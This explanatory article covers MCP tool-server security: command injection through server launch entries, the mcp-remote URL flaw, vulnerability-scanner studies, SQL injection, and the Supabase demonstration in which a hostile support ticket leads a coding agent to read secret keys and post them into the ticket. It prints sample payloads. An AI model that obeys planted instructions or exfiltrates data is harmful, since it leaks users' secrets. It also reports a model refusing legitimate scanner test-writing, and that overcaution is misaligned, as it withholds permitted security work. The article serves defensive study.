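### How a client starts a local server

A client can reach a server over the network, or it can start the server itself as a program on the same machine. In the local case, the two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. The protocol calls this the stdio transport. The entry for a local server that looks up support tickets might look like this:

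```json
"tickets": { "command": "python", "args": ["tickets_server.py"] }
```

The client starts Python with that one argument, sends it a first message and waits for a reply. According to the security company Cantina, the official Python kit stores the exact contents of such an entry: a command, a list of arguments and, optionally, environment variables.

Now suppose someone changes the entry:

```json
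"tickets": { "command": "echo", "args": ["INJECTED"] }
```

The client starts `echo`, which prints INJECTED and exits. That text is not a valid protocol message, so the client reports an error, but the command has already run. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a technical report from the security software vendor OX Security, attributes a family of flaws to this order of events.

Removing the shell fixed the port-lookup tool, but it doesn't help here. The command and its arguments are already passed separately, and an attacker who chooses the command doesn't need to inject another.

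The order of events would also be hard to change, because a client can't tell whether a program is an MCP server without starting it and waiting for an answer. Even then, a hostile program can answer correctly and still do damage. The risk depends mainly on who wrote the entry. On a developer's own laptop, that is usually the developer, who could have typed the same command into a terminal.

### Who could write the entry

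OX Security published its findings on 15 April 2026. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the company found the behaviour in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that lets developers add their own local server. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says the behaviour is in the official kits for every supported language, including Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. The company made more than 30 disclosures, which led to at least ten CVEs, and ran commands on six live services.

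The two large figures in that title reflect how widely people use the kits more than how many systems an attacker could enter, because they include applications whose developers wrote the launch command into the code, where no outsider can change it. A firmer figure is the more than 915 copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, that OX Security found open to the internet. LangFlow gave a session token to any visitor, who could then add a local server with a command of their choice.

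In the other products, people or programs besides the machine's owner could write the entry in different ways:

- GPT Researcher runs on the user's own machine, but a hostile web page that the user opened could send it a launch entry.
- The web forms of Letta and DocsGPT, two agent platforms, offered only network connections. Their servers still accepted a local launch entry from anyone who edited the request by hand.
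- In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent could edit the settings file. Text on a web page could mislead it into adding a server, which the editor started immediately.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot required at least one user action before such an edit, so their makers did not count it as a vulnerability. OX Security objects that a user may approve the edit without knowing what it contains, and the approval rates for permission prompts suggest that many would.

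**LiteLLM** is a gateway that passes an organisation's requests on to many model providers. Users could add an MCP server by submitting a launch entry, and the gateway ran the command in that entry on its own host. This flaw is CVE-2026-30623. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, stress in *Security Update* (2026) that an attacker needed a valid key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, which is probably too high because that score is usually given to flaws that require no login.

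A valid key may offer little protection in an organisation that issues one to every employee. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) describes a companion flaw in two functions that let users test a server before saving it. Both functions accepted a full launch entry and started the command without checking the user's role, so even a low-privilege key was enough to run commands. The developer site tech-for-dev reports that on 9 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of those under active attack.

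LiteLLM's fix rejects any command outside a list of seven, which includes Python, Node.js, Docker and `npx`, a program that downloads and runs JavaScript packages. The gateway checks the command when a request arrives and again just before launch, so that it also catches bad entries saved under older versions. Only administrators can now use the test functions. This restriction probably provides most of the protection, because the list includes interpreters, which can run arbitrary code, and the fix as Dholakia and Jaffer describe it checks only the command's name.

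Flowise, a visual tool for building agents, already permitted only certain commands and filtered special characters when OX Security examined it, but the permitted commands included `npx`, which has an option that takes a command to run. According to GCVE's *GHSA-C9GW-HVQQ-F33R* (2026), a copy of the GitHub advisory for CVE-2026-40933, any logged-in user could add a server entry that used this option. The flaw affected versions up to 3.0.13, and Flowise fixed it in 3.1.0.

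OSV's *CVE-2026-73601* (2026), published in August, describes two more ways to bypass Flowise's repaired checks in versions before 3.1.3. One used environment variables that change Python's behavior, and the other used the folder in which Node.js started. Like the list in `mcp-shell`, Flowise's checks did not account for every input to the programs they permitted. The maintainers of Upsonic, an agent framework with the same weakness in its list, added a warning to users instead of a repair.

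### Whether the protocol is at fault

OX Security says the cause is "an architectural design decision" in the official kits, and that one fix there would protect every product built on them. It says it repeatedly asked Anthropic for this fix and that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected".

VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only on-the-record comment was the word "expected" and that the company published no separate statement. According to OX Security, Anthropic's fuller position is that the launch method is a secure default and developers must check their inputs.

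The Model Context Protocol project's own *Security Policy* is consistent with this. It states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport is not a sandbox. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical commentary, collects similar answers from other makers. LangChain, whose library starts servers in the same way, replied that application authors must validate input from untrusted sources.

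Some of OX Security's proposed repairs are weaker than others. A general list of permitted commands in the kits would run into the problem Flowise had, because local servers commonly start through Python or `npx` and the list would have to allow both. OX Security also proposes launching only servers that come with an approved manifest, a file that declares what to run. That would leave the decision to whoever approves manifests, and their approval may be a weak check, since OX Security got a test entry into 9 of the 11 server directories it tried.

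A third proposal is a switch that developers must set before a kit will run arbitrary commands. In OX Security's sketch, the developer sets it even to start an ordinary Python script:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"],
                      allow_unsafe_command_execution=True)
```

The kit receives only text, so it can't distinguish a command written by the developer from one written by a website visitor. If every local server needs the switch, developers will copy it along with the rest of the example, and it will soon be useless as a warning.

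The best proposal is for developers to define the permitted servers in advance and let users choose among them. Developers can already do this with existing kits, but a kit can't do it for them, because only the application's author or operator knows which servers the application should offer.

ARMO, another security vendor, accepts that the research is real but objects that many tools on a developer's machine turn settings into commands. This is a fair defence of the launch mechanism, but a weaker one for products that moved the setting from a file on the owner's machine into a web form.

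OX Security's better argument is that so many teams made the same mistake. The Python kit's description of the `command` field is "The executable to run to start the server", which doesn't mention untrusted input. A clear warning would take almost no effort to add and might have prevented several of these flaws. But the company overstates its case when it lists the port-lookup flaw, CVE-2025-54994, as an example of the same core issue. That flaw came from how a tool in the template used its argument, so no change to the launch step would have prevented it.

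On balance, the maintainers are right that the feature is meant to start programs, and the exploitable flaws were in the applications that let other people choose the program. They can still be blamed for doing little to warn developers.

According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, Anthropic's only apparent action was an update advising people to use these adapters "with caution". The Model Context Protocol's security guidance now requires any client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the whole command, label it as dangerous and get the user's approval. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox. The approval rule protects a laptop's owner from a hostile installation link, but it would not have protected LiteLLM, where the attacker would have approved their own command.

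The protocol's July revision did not resolve this problem either. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) lists the revision's main improvements as a stateless core, a new login system and interfaces that servers can supply. Under the current security policy, clients still start local servers with roughly the client's own privileges. A stricter design remains possible, since the project's Security Interest Group lists the isolation of these processes as a topic it shares with the transports group (Model Context Protocol).

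### An address from a remote server

A launch entry can be exactly what the user intended and still lead to an injected command, as happened with `mcp-remote` (CVE-2025-6514). This package lets clients that can only start local servers reach remote ones. The client starts `mcp-remote` as a local server, and the package forwards the client's messages to an address in the entry's arguments.

JFrog, a security company, found the flaw, and its report *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes what happens next. The remote server replies that the user must log in. `mcp-remote` requests the login page's address from the server, then passes the address it receives to a software package that opens it in the user's browser.

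On Windows, that package placed the address in a PowerShell command. Like a Unix shell, PowerShell runs the text inside `$(...)` as a command, so a hostile server could put a command in the address. The code first checked that the text had the form of an address, and this check replaced spaces with codes, which limited what an attacker could write. But the researchers found an unusual kind of address that kept its spaces, which gave them full control of the command.

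On macOS and Linux, the package opened the address without a shell. An address that pointed to a file on the machine could still start a program, though the attacker had little control over the program's arguments.

JFrog rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and was fixed in 0.1.16. An attacker could set up a malicious server or take over an honest one. If the entry used an unencrypted `http` address, someone on the same local network could also intercept the connection and send the hostile reply.

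The protocol's guidance now has two rules for such addresses. Clients must accept only web addresses, with unencrypted ones allowed only for servers on the same machine during development, and they must never open an address through a shell. Both rules are necessary. JFrog showed that an ordinary web address with an expression in the site's name could still start a program through PowerShell, and the macOS and Linux results show that opening an address that points to a program can run it even without a shell.

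### Protecting the launch entry

An application that lets users choose servers should accept only a name and look up the rest:

```python
SERVERS = {
    "tickets": {"command": "python", "args": ["tickets_server.py"]},
}
entry = SERVERS[requested_name]
```

A request that matches no name starts nothing, as with the named scripts in `mcp-shell`. Flowise's list approved only the program and let the user supply its arguments. Here the operator sets both in advance, and should do the same for the environment variables and working folder.

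The drawback is that users can't add a local server until an administrator has reviewed it. They can still connect to remote servers, which don't start a program on the application's host, so a hosted service may be able to refuse local servers altogether. The service has to enforce that refusal on its own server, because just leaving the option off the form, as Letta and DocsGPT did, isn't enough.

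The code that a fixed entry runs can also change. If the entry names a package without a version number, `npx` may later download a newer release. If it names a script that the agent can edit, the agent can replace the script. The operator should specify an exact version and keep the script where the agent can't write.

The settings file should get the same protection as a team's code. Some clients read it from inside the project folder, where a sandboxed coding agent can normally write. Unless a separate sandbox rule blocks changes to the file, a misled agent can add an entry that the client later runs outside the sandbox.

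If people need to change launch entries through a running application, the application should require an administrator's login. An ordinary login may not keep strangers out. Bisheng, another platform on OX Security's list, let anyone register an account, and LangFlow issued its tokens automatically. An application that runs only on the user's machine also needs a login, because a web page in the user's browser can send requests to it, as in the GPT Researcher case.

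Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports because their products already run these commands in a container. OX Security concedes that the container keeps an attacker away from other users' data, but points out that the attacker can still use the vendor's computers to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

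## A scan of 39,884 tool servers for injection flaws

Researchers found the flaws in the port-lookup tool, `mcp-shell` and LiteLLM one product at a time, so those cases can't show how common such flaws are. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *VIPER-MCP* by running an automatic scanner of the same name on 39,884 MCP server repositories from GitHub. The scanner found 106 previously unreported flaws, which have led to 67 CVE numbers so far. That is roughly one flaw for every 376 repositories, but the true rate may be higher because the scanner counted a flaw only after an agent had triggered it.

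VIPER-MCP looks for command injection and two related flaws. In path traversal, a file name such as `../notes.txt` leads a tool outside the folder it should stay in. In server-side request forgery, the server sends a request to an address the attacker chooses, which may be on a private network the attacker can't reach directly.

### Following an input through the code

The scanner's first stage uses taint analysis, a method of following an input through a program's code to see whether it can reach a dangerous function. Suppose a tool receives a company name from the model and runs this code:

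```js
const name = company.trim();
const line = `lookup ${name}`;
exec(line);
```

The analysis marks `company` as tainted because it comes from outside the program. `trim` only removes spaces at the ends, so `name` is tainted too, and so is `line`, which contains it. The tainted text reaches `exec`, and the analysis reports the whole path. It would not report the path if it recognised a safeguard along it, such as code that escapes shell characters.

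VIPER-MCP has a list of 367 dangerous functions, 274 for Python and 93 for JavaScript and TypeScript. The basic analysis reports only the file in which a path begins. Because a server may offer dozens of tools, a second pass identifies which tool contains the path. In a later test, the scanner missed 7.7% of the flawed servers with that pass and 34.6% without it.

Taint analysis doesn't run the program, so it is fast, averaging 83 seconds per server, and can examine code that a live test might never reach. It also raises false alarms. The Node.js function `spawn`, like `execFile`, normally passes its arguments to a program without a shell. VIPER-MCP's rules treat tainted text in those arguments as dangerous, so they can flag a tool that has already adopted the recommended fix.

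The port-lookup tool would also be a hard case, because reading its code reveals the unsafe line but not whether a hostile value can get past the schema.

### Having an agent trigger the flaw

The second stage tests each suspicious path on a running server. VIPER-MCP starts the server in an isolated environment, connects an agent to it, and gives the agent a request that should make it call the suspicious tool. It attaches monitoring code to the dangerous functions to record what reaches them. The attacker in this test controls only text that the agent reads and can't call the server directly.

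A flaw counted toward the 106 only if the agent chose the right tool, the hostile value reached the dangerous function, and the run had a visible effect, like INJECTED appearing in the port tool's output. Checking this takes far longer than reading the code. Sun and colleagues timed 500 servers at an average of about 15 minutes each, so one machine would need about 14 months to test the whole collection.

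The agents often rewrote suspicious arguments into harmless ones before sending them, but hostile values still got through in all 106 cases, so operators can't rely on the rewriting for protection.

Changing the agent's model made little difference. The scanner ran on 130 servers with known flaws, using each of five models as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to write the test requests. It triggered a flaw on 83 to 88 of the servers, depending on the agent's model. All five models are weaker than the best current ones, so newer agents may do better, but a server's safety shouldn't depend on which model its users connect.

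The choice of model for writing and judging the tests mattered much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused that work, and the scanner then triggered flaws on at most 2 of the 130 servers. With GPT-5.4, the model used for the large scan, the scanner triggered flaws on 120. The large scan might therefore have produced a very different total from the same code with a different model.

Of the 66 entries in the paper's list of flaws with CVE numbers, 34 are command injection, 23 are path traversal, 8 are request forgery, and one combines the last two. For command injection, the paper recommends passing arguments as a list, which worked for the port tool and is the strongest fix it reports developers using. Path traversal has no equally clean repair. The server has to work out the full path, following any links and `..` steps, before it checks that the path lies inside the permitted folder. Otherwise,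 it can approve a path that leads outside the folder.

### A test against two other scanners

To estimate how many flaws the scanner misses, Sun and colleagues assembled 130 flawed servers and 130 clean ones, which two security experts had checked by hand. They ran two existing scanners on the same servers. MCPSafetyScanner uses several cooperating agents to probe a running server without seeing its code. Cisco's MCP Scanner uses a language model to judge the server's tool descriptions and other published details.

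| Scanner | Flawed servers missed | Clean servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |

An alert from either of the two older scanners was almost no evidence that a server had one of these flaws. Cisco's scanner flagged 35 flawed servers and 32 clean ones, and MCPSafetyScanner flagged 47 flawed servers and 56 clean ones. Both scanners also look for other dangers, though, and the researchers had to convert MCPSafetyScanner's free-text reports into yes-or-no verdicts for the comparison.

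A scanner that reads only descriptions can't do much better on this kind of flaw. The port-lookup tool would take the same argument before and after its repair, and could have the same description, "Find which program is using a port". A scanner that never reads the code has to give both versions the same result, although only one contains the flaw. It is also likely to flag a tool that deletes files or starts programs because the description sounds dangerous, even if the code checks every argument properly. MCPSafetyScanner does run the server, but without the code to guide it, it often fails to reach the vulnerable part.

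VIPER-MCP's score is somewhat inflated because it had discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers itself during the large scan. The 10 servers it missed had kinds of flaws it doesn't look for, so they must all be among the other 63, which means it missed about 16% of those. The absence of false alarms also follows largely from the method, since a clean server should never produce the effect that the scanner requires to report a flaw.

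Many other scanners seem unreliable. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran existing scanners on a much larger collection of servers, and the scanners rated 96.89% of them risky. When they checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. The scanners also gave conflicting results.

### Why 106 is a minimum

Sun and colleagues excluded SQL injection and code injection, in which a program runs the input as part of its own code. They also excluded tools meant to run commands, so the `shell_exec` tool in `mcp-shell` would not count, however easily a stranger could misuse it. Their definition also excludes option injection, because no shell is involved, so the scan would not have targeted the flaw in Anthropic's Git server.

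The scanner reads only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which cover 83.7% of servers by the researchers' estimate. It also has to start a server before it can confirm a flaw, and some servers depend on outside services that weren't available during the scan. The number of servers it couldn't start may be large. Chen and colleagues used agents to repair broken installations automatically, but still got only a little over 37,000 of their 64,611 different servers ready for live testing.

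The scan also does not cover logic errors, faulty logins or information leaks. A server that hands one customer's records to another could pass, because this can happen without a hostile value reaching a dangerous function.

The scan covers open-source code rather than the servers people use. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers on the public internet, argues that source code can't show how a running copy is set up, including who may access it. Some of the 106 flaws may be in projects that nobody runs, while a server with sound code is still dangerous if its operator lets strangers call its tools. The scan gives a minimum count of flaws in public code, but it doesn't measure how many working systems an attacker could enter.

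### Why estimates differ so much

The share of servers found to be flawed or risky ranges from well under 1% to almost all, depending on the study. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) is a useful comparison with VIPER-MCP because it also examined code, though without running it.

In mid-2025 the researchers collected 67,057 entries from six registries, which are directories of servers. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns linked to known mistakes, on servers from four of the registries and checked whether each match lay inside a tool. On one registry, mcp.so, this method flagged 377 of 8,484 servers, or 4.44%. The researchers read the code of 41 flagged servers and confirmed the flaw in 37. If that proportion holds for all 377, about 4% of the servers on mcp.so had a real flaw. VIPER-MCP found 106 flaws, or fewer than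 0.3 per 100 repositories.

Different standards of proof probably explain much of this gap. Li and Gao counted a flaw if a tool argument flowed into a dangerous function without any check, whereas VIPER-MCP also required an agent to choose the tool, pass the value on and cause a visible effect. A real flaw can fail that test if the server doesn't start or the scanner runs out of attempts.

The two studies also counted different things. *A First Look* includes SQL injection and code injection, such as a tool that passes its argument to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. *A First Look* makes no exception for tools meant to run code, and it counts flaws that others had already reported, whereas VIPER-MCP's 106 are all new. The sets of servers differ as well. *A First Look* counted only servers whose tools it could extract from the code, while a search of GitHub by keyword may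 bring in many unfinished experiments.

Even within *A First Look*, the rate varies from 4.44% on mcp.so to 1.2% on MCP Store, another registry. The paper suggests that MCP Store vets its entries better, which seems doubtful because MCP Store had the largest share of entries that led to empty repositories, and even light vetting would have removed those. Across the four registries, the scan flagged 833 of about 31,000 servers, or 2.7%, although some entries point to the same repository.

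The security company Trend Micro reached a similar figure with a different method. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent search more than 19,000 repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass cut these to just over 15,000. They then had another agent check a random sample of 2,287 and reviewed by hand the 438 it kept. Only 93 were exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

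From this they estimate 600 to 1,650 exploitable flaws in the whole collection, most likely about 770. But they mistakenly multiplied 4.1% by the number of repositories, when 4.1% is a share of alerts. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 alerts gives about 610, near the bottom of their range. The true number could still be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 sampled alerts that the last agent had discarded. SQL injection was the most common type among the 93, at 26%, so VIPER-MCP's total is noticeably lower for leaving it out, but that can't explain most of the difference.

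*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Montpellier and Dartmouth studied 273 open-source servers and found verified flaws in 118 of them, or 43%. Their system, ToFu, gives each tool hostile arguments that fit its schema and checks whether the tool behaves as described. For example, a tool has a flaw if its description says it reads files only in one folder but it opens a file elsewhere. Many such failures matter, but the study didn't establish that an attacker could exploit each one in a deployed system. It also counted types of flaw that the other studies ignore, such as log injection, in which hostile text ends up in a server's records.

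Published vulnerability records are a poor guide to how common these flaws are, because someone has to look for a flaw and report it first. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found only 24 genuine MCP flaws among 119 CVE records as of February 2026, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also searched GitHub security notices and issues, and found 53 flaws in 45 servers. Sun and colleagues found 63 earlier CVEs for servers in the languages their scanner supports, and their own 67 more than doubled that total.

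The studies that judged flaws by reading the code give the most useful estimate for an operator choosing an open-source server. They suggest that a few percent of servers contain an injection flaw that an expert would accept as real. An agent often connects to several servers, so the chance that at least one is flawed is higher.

### Judging a server by its descriptions alone

Many servers have no public code to scan. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, counted 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, of which 3,007 (16%) offered only a remote address, with no source code or downloadable package. In September the group published a test of how much an analyst can learn about these servers from their tool descriptions.

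MCPSec looks for openings to prompt injection. It uses a language model to guess where a tool's data comes from, whether a stranger could write some of it, and whether that text would reach the agent's model in a form that can carry instructions. A tool counted as vulnerable if a stranger's text could reach the model in such a form, even if no model would follow the instructions in it.

You can learn far more from a tool's description about whether it passes strangers' writing to the model than about whether it is open to command injection. A tool that returns the text of web pages has to pass on such writing, whatever its code looks like, but the description of a port lookup doesn't show whether the code starts a shell.

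The researchers tested MCPSec on 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers without showing it the code. Using harmless tests, they confirmed that 95 of the tools were vulnerable. MCPSec flagged 94 of these, but it flagged 143 tools in all (81%), and flagging every tool would have found all 95. An ordinary agent given the same descriptions flagged 98 tools, including 81 of the vulnerable ones. MCPSec therefore found 13 more vulnerable tools than the agent but flagged 45 more tools overall.

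It is unclear how many of the extra alerts were false. The researchers couldn't safely test some tools, so the 82 they didn't confirm aren't necessarily safe. They read the source code of all 143 flagged tools and found 35 of the predicted attacks implausible. In most of the failed predictions, the tool reduced the outside text to a value such as an ID number or status code, or reworked it so that hostile instructions wouldn't survive. Deliberate defences were rare, and 132 of the 143 tools did nothing to filter outside text before returning it.

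At an average of $1.65 per server, the method is a cheap way to decide which tools need a closer look, and it may be the only analysis an outsider can do on a closed server. Zhang and colleagues expect it to also suit SQL injection and path traversal, though they tested it only on prompt injection. It would probably raise many more false alarms there. A tool that searches a database can have the same description whether its code joins strings or uses a parameterised query, so the method would have to flag nearly every such tool.

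## Database tools: injected SQL and the Supabase support-ticket demonstration

An attacker can get private data out of a database tool through SQL injection or by misleading the model into writing a query the user never wanted. The results can look identical, but fixing the SQL injection flaw does not stop the model from being misled.

### Queries built by joining strings

Programs read and change database tables by sending queries in a language called SQL. Suppose a tool finds a company's support tickets with this code:

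```python
db.execute(f"SELECT id, subject FROM tickets WHERE company = '{company}'")
```

For Northwind, the query ends in `company = 'Northwind'`, and the database returns the number and subject line of each of that company's tickets. Now suppose the model copies this "company name" from a web form:

```text
x' UNION SELECT 0, 'INJECTED' --
```

The query becomes:

```sql
SELECT id, subject FROM tickets WHERE company = 'x' UNION SELECT 0, 'INJECTED' --'
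```

The quotation mark after `x` ends the company name. `UNION` adds the results of another query, and `--` makes the database ignore the rest of the line. The tool therefore returns a ticket that isn't in the table, numbered 0 with the subject INJECTED. An attacker could request columns from a private table instead. The flaw also affects honest customers, because the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien ends the value early and causes a database error.

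A parameterised query sends the value separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT id, subject FROM tickets WHERE company = ?", (company,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the value. The database works out the structure of the query without the value, so the value can't change that structure. When the value is the hostile text, the database looks for a company with that entire text as its name and finds none. O'Brien's tickets come back normally.

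A test of the repair should check what a hostile value can do, since developers can write a parameterised query in many ways. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure code, gives an example from NocoBase, a platform for building business applications. Four repairs by coding agents sent the values as parameters, but the human-written tests rejected them because their wording didn't match the original fix. All four passed the paper's better test, which put a secret in another table and checked whether a hostile value could retrieve it.

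A query parameter can only supply a value, not a table name, column name or sort direction. The database needs the table and column names to plan the query, so `SELECT * FROM ?` is an error. If the model is allowed to choose the table, the code should look up its choice in a fixed list and put the name from the list into the query.

A value can also have a special meaning inside a query whose structure is safe, much as a hyphen can turn a program's argument into an option. In a `LIKE` search, which finds partial matches, the character `%` matches any text. A search with only `%` as its parameter would return every company's tickets.

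Developers of agent tools still make basic SQL injection mistakes. Akamai, a cloud and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found flaws in the servers for three widely used projects, including SQL injection in the one for Apache Doris, an analytics database. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) describes another case in a small server for SQLite, which stores a database in a single file. In early May, the fix was in the project's code but not yet in a released version.

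### When the model writes the whole query

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports a similar flaw in Anthropic's reference MCP server for SQLite. It describes the cause as code that joins user input into a query. But the line it marks as vulnerable passes the tool's entire `query` argument to the database:

```python
results = db._execute_query(arguments["query"])
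```

If the model writes a customer's words directly into the SQL query that stores their ticket, a quotation mark in the ticket can end the value early, just as it can when code builds the query by joining strings.

Trend Micro's example is a support system that checks "pending" tickets for hostile instructions before an agent handles those marked "open". An attacker uses SQL injection to skip the check, sending a ticket whose text ends its own database entry and adds another that is already marked open. The added ticket contains a hidden prompt injection, which makes the agent email a file of customer data to the attacker.

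As a quick fix, Trend Micro suggests that the tool accept a list of values alongside the query and refuse any query containing a semicolon. The list doesn't help if the model still writes customers' words into the query, and the semicolon check can miss this attack because a single `INSERT` statement can add several rows.

A narrow `add_ticket` tool would be safer. It could accept only the company and the message, pass both as parameters to a fixed query, and always mark the new ticket as pending. Hostile text would then stay in the message, where the check could examine it.

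Anthropic had archived the server on 29 May 2025, two weeks before Trend Micro reported the flaw. Anthropic replied that the report was out of scope because the code was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. The project carried a clear warning against using the code in production, but people had copied it more than 5,000 times, and nobody knows how many of those copies handle real data.

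### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides web applications with databases built on open-source Postgres. Its MCP server includes a tool, `execute_sql`, that runs any query the model writes. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how a customer could exploit this through a support ticket. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the attack on 6 July, and *When AI Has Root*, by the security vendor Pomerium, adds details of the setup.

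The example system stored customers' messages in one table and the company's secret keys for outside services in another, called `integration_tokens`. Each person or program used the database under a role, an identity with its own permissions. The system also had row-level security, which is a set of database rules about which rows a role may read or change. A rule for customers might look like this:

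```sql
CREATE POLICY own_messages ON support_messages
  FOR SELECT USING (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

`auth.uid()` returns the ID of the logged-in user. If a customer's browser requests every message, Postgres returns only that customer's messages. Supabase applications rely heavily on such rules because their web pages contain a public key to the database. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* reports that researchers at the security company UpGuard could read tables in 16,326 Supabase databases, often because developers had left row-level security off or written its rules badly.

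General Analysis had row-level security switched on, and the attack still worked:

1. The attacker submits a support ticket. Its message is addressed to the developer's coding assistant and asks it to read `integration_tokens` and post the contents in the same ticket. The attacker's own role can only create tickets and messages.
2. The ticket waits in the queue. Support staff can read and answer it, but their role can't open the table of keys.
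3. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, for the latest support tickets. The agent reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server under a role called `service_role`.
4. The agent fetches the ticket, so the attacker's message enters the same context as the developer's request.
5. The model follows the message. It runs one query that reads every row of `integration_tokens` and another that adds the rows to the ticket as a new message.
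6. The attacker reloads the ticket and reads the keys.

Row-level security didn't restrict the agent because `service_role` is designed to bypass it. A company's own software sometimes needs access to every row, for instance to prepare each customer's monthly bill. Supabase's documentation warns developers never to expose this role's key to customers. The developer hadn't exposed the key, but the agent read a customer's text and acted on it with the role's full powers. Pomerium calls this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a more powerful program to act for them.

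The attack was a staged demonstration, though Gaire and colleagues present it as a real incident. Supabase stated in its formal reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way.

Parameterised queries would not have prevented the attack. They stop a value from changing a query's structure, but here the model wrote two ordinary queries, and the one that posted the keys would have worked just as well with the keys passed as parameters. Checking the queries for suspicious syntax would have found nothing, because a developer might run the same ones for good reasons. Checking the ticket for SQL would also have failed if the request was in plain English.

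A filter for hostile instructions might have caught this ticket. Gaire and colleagues cite a post-mortem that recommended one, and Pomerium suggests looking for commands and fragments of SQL. But an attacker can reword the request, and honest customers also write commands and paste database errors into tickets. Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* recreates the attack with the hostile request placed after an ordinary complaint that an app isn't syncing.

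### The lethal trifecta

Such theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, reads text that a stranger may have written, and can send information somewhere the stranger can see it. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

Most of these attacks depend on a user connecting several servers that together meet the conditions. Supabase's server met all of them by itself, because the ticket thread was both the source of the instructions and the place where the keys were leaked.

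Supabase's reply restates the conditions for the attack as a model that interprets natural language, tools that the model calls on its own, and access to sensitive data. This list describes nearly every useful agent, and it is much less helpful for choosing a defence because it omits untrusted text and a way to send data out.

Willison's conditions are about data theft, so an agent that doesn't meet all of them can still do damage. For example, a stranger's ticket could mislead an agent into deleting other tickets, even if the database held nothing private.

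The conditions make it easier to compare the defences proposed for the support-ticket attack:

| Defence | Condition removed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The way out through the database | Other tools may send data |
| A role without access to the keys | Access to the keys | The agent can still read customers' messages |
| Limiting the server to one project | None, as the tickets and keys shared a project | Everything in that project |
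| Separate contexts for tickets and queries | Strangers' text in the context that writes queries | Text that passes between the contexts |
| A test database | Private data | Real data that someone copied into it |
| Warnings around query results | None | The model may ignore the warning |
| Approving each tool call | None | The developer may approve without reading |

### Defences that remove a condition

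Read-only mode makes Supabase's server run every query as a database user that can't write, and disables the server's other tools that make changes. With this mode on, the agent in the demonstration could still have read the keys, but it couldn't have added them to the ticket. Willison nevertheless sees an "enormous risk" in connecting an agent to private data this way. If the developer also connects a server that sends email or opens web addresses, the agent has another way to send the keys out.

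Read-only access also has to be enforced through the database user's permissions. A reference MCP server for Postgres ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of statements that the database handles as a unit, and then cancelled the transaction. Datadog Security Labs found that the server accepted several statements in one string, so a string could end the transaction and then change data. Restricting the database user avoids this problem, because the database enforces the user's permissions however the agent connects, and ending a transaction doesn't change them. Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents*, a guide from a Postgres hosting company, recommends a dedicated read-only role for the same reason.

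**A limited role** can also restrict what the agent reads:

```sql
CREATE ROLE ticket_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON support_tickets, support_messages TO ticket_reader;
```

Postgres rejects any query by this role on `integration_tokens` because nobody has granted the role access. If the ticket tables use row-level security, the role also needs a policy that lets it read the tickets, because Postgres otherwise returns no rows to an ordinary role.

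This would have protected the keys. But if the developer also let the role add messages, an attacker could have the agent copy other customers' tickets into the attacker's own thread. A role that can only read tickets is safer, but it can't create tables or change the database's structure, which is much of what developers want from Supabase's server. They would need another connection for that.

*Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, from Tansive, the developer of an open-source agent tool, describes a more flexible arrangement. Each user role has its own connection, and a script checks which tables a query uses before it reaches the database. The support role can use only the ticket tables. The operations role can read the keys but not tables that contain customers' text.

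Tansive's developer notes that Postgres roles could handle this particular case. They would probably be more dependable, because a script that reads the query may miss a table that is opened by a stored function and not named in the query. With either approach, a developer should start a new conversation when switching roles. Otherwise, a hostile ticket from the earlier work may still be in the context when the agent gains access to the keys.

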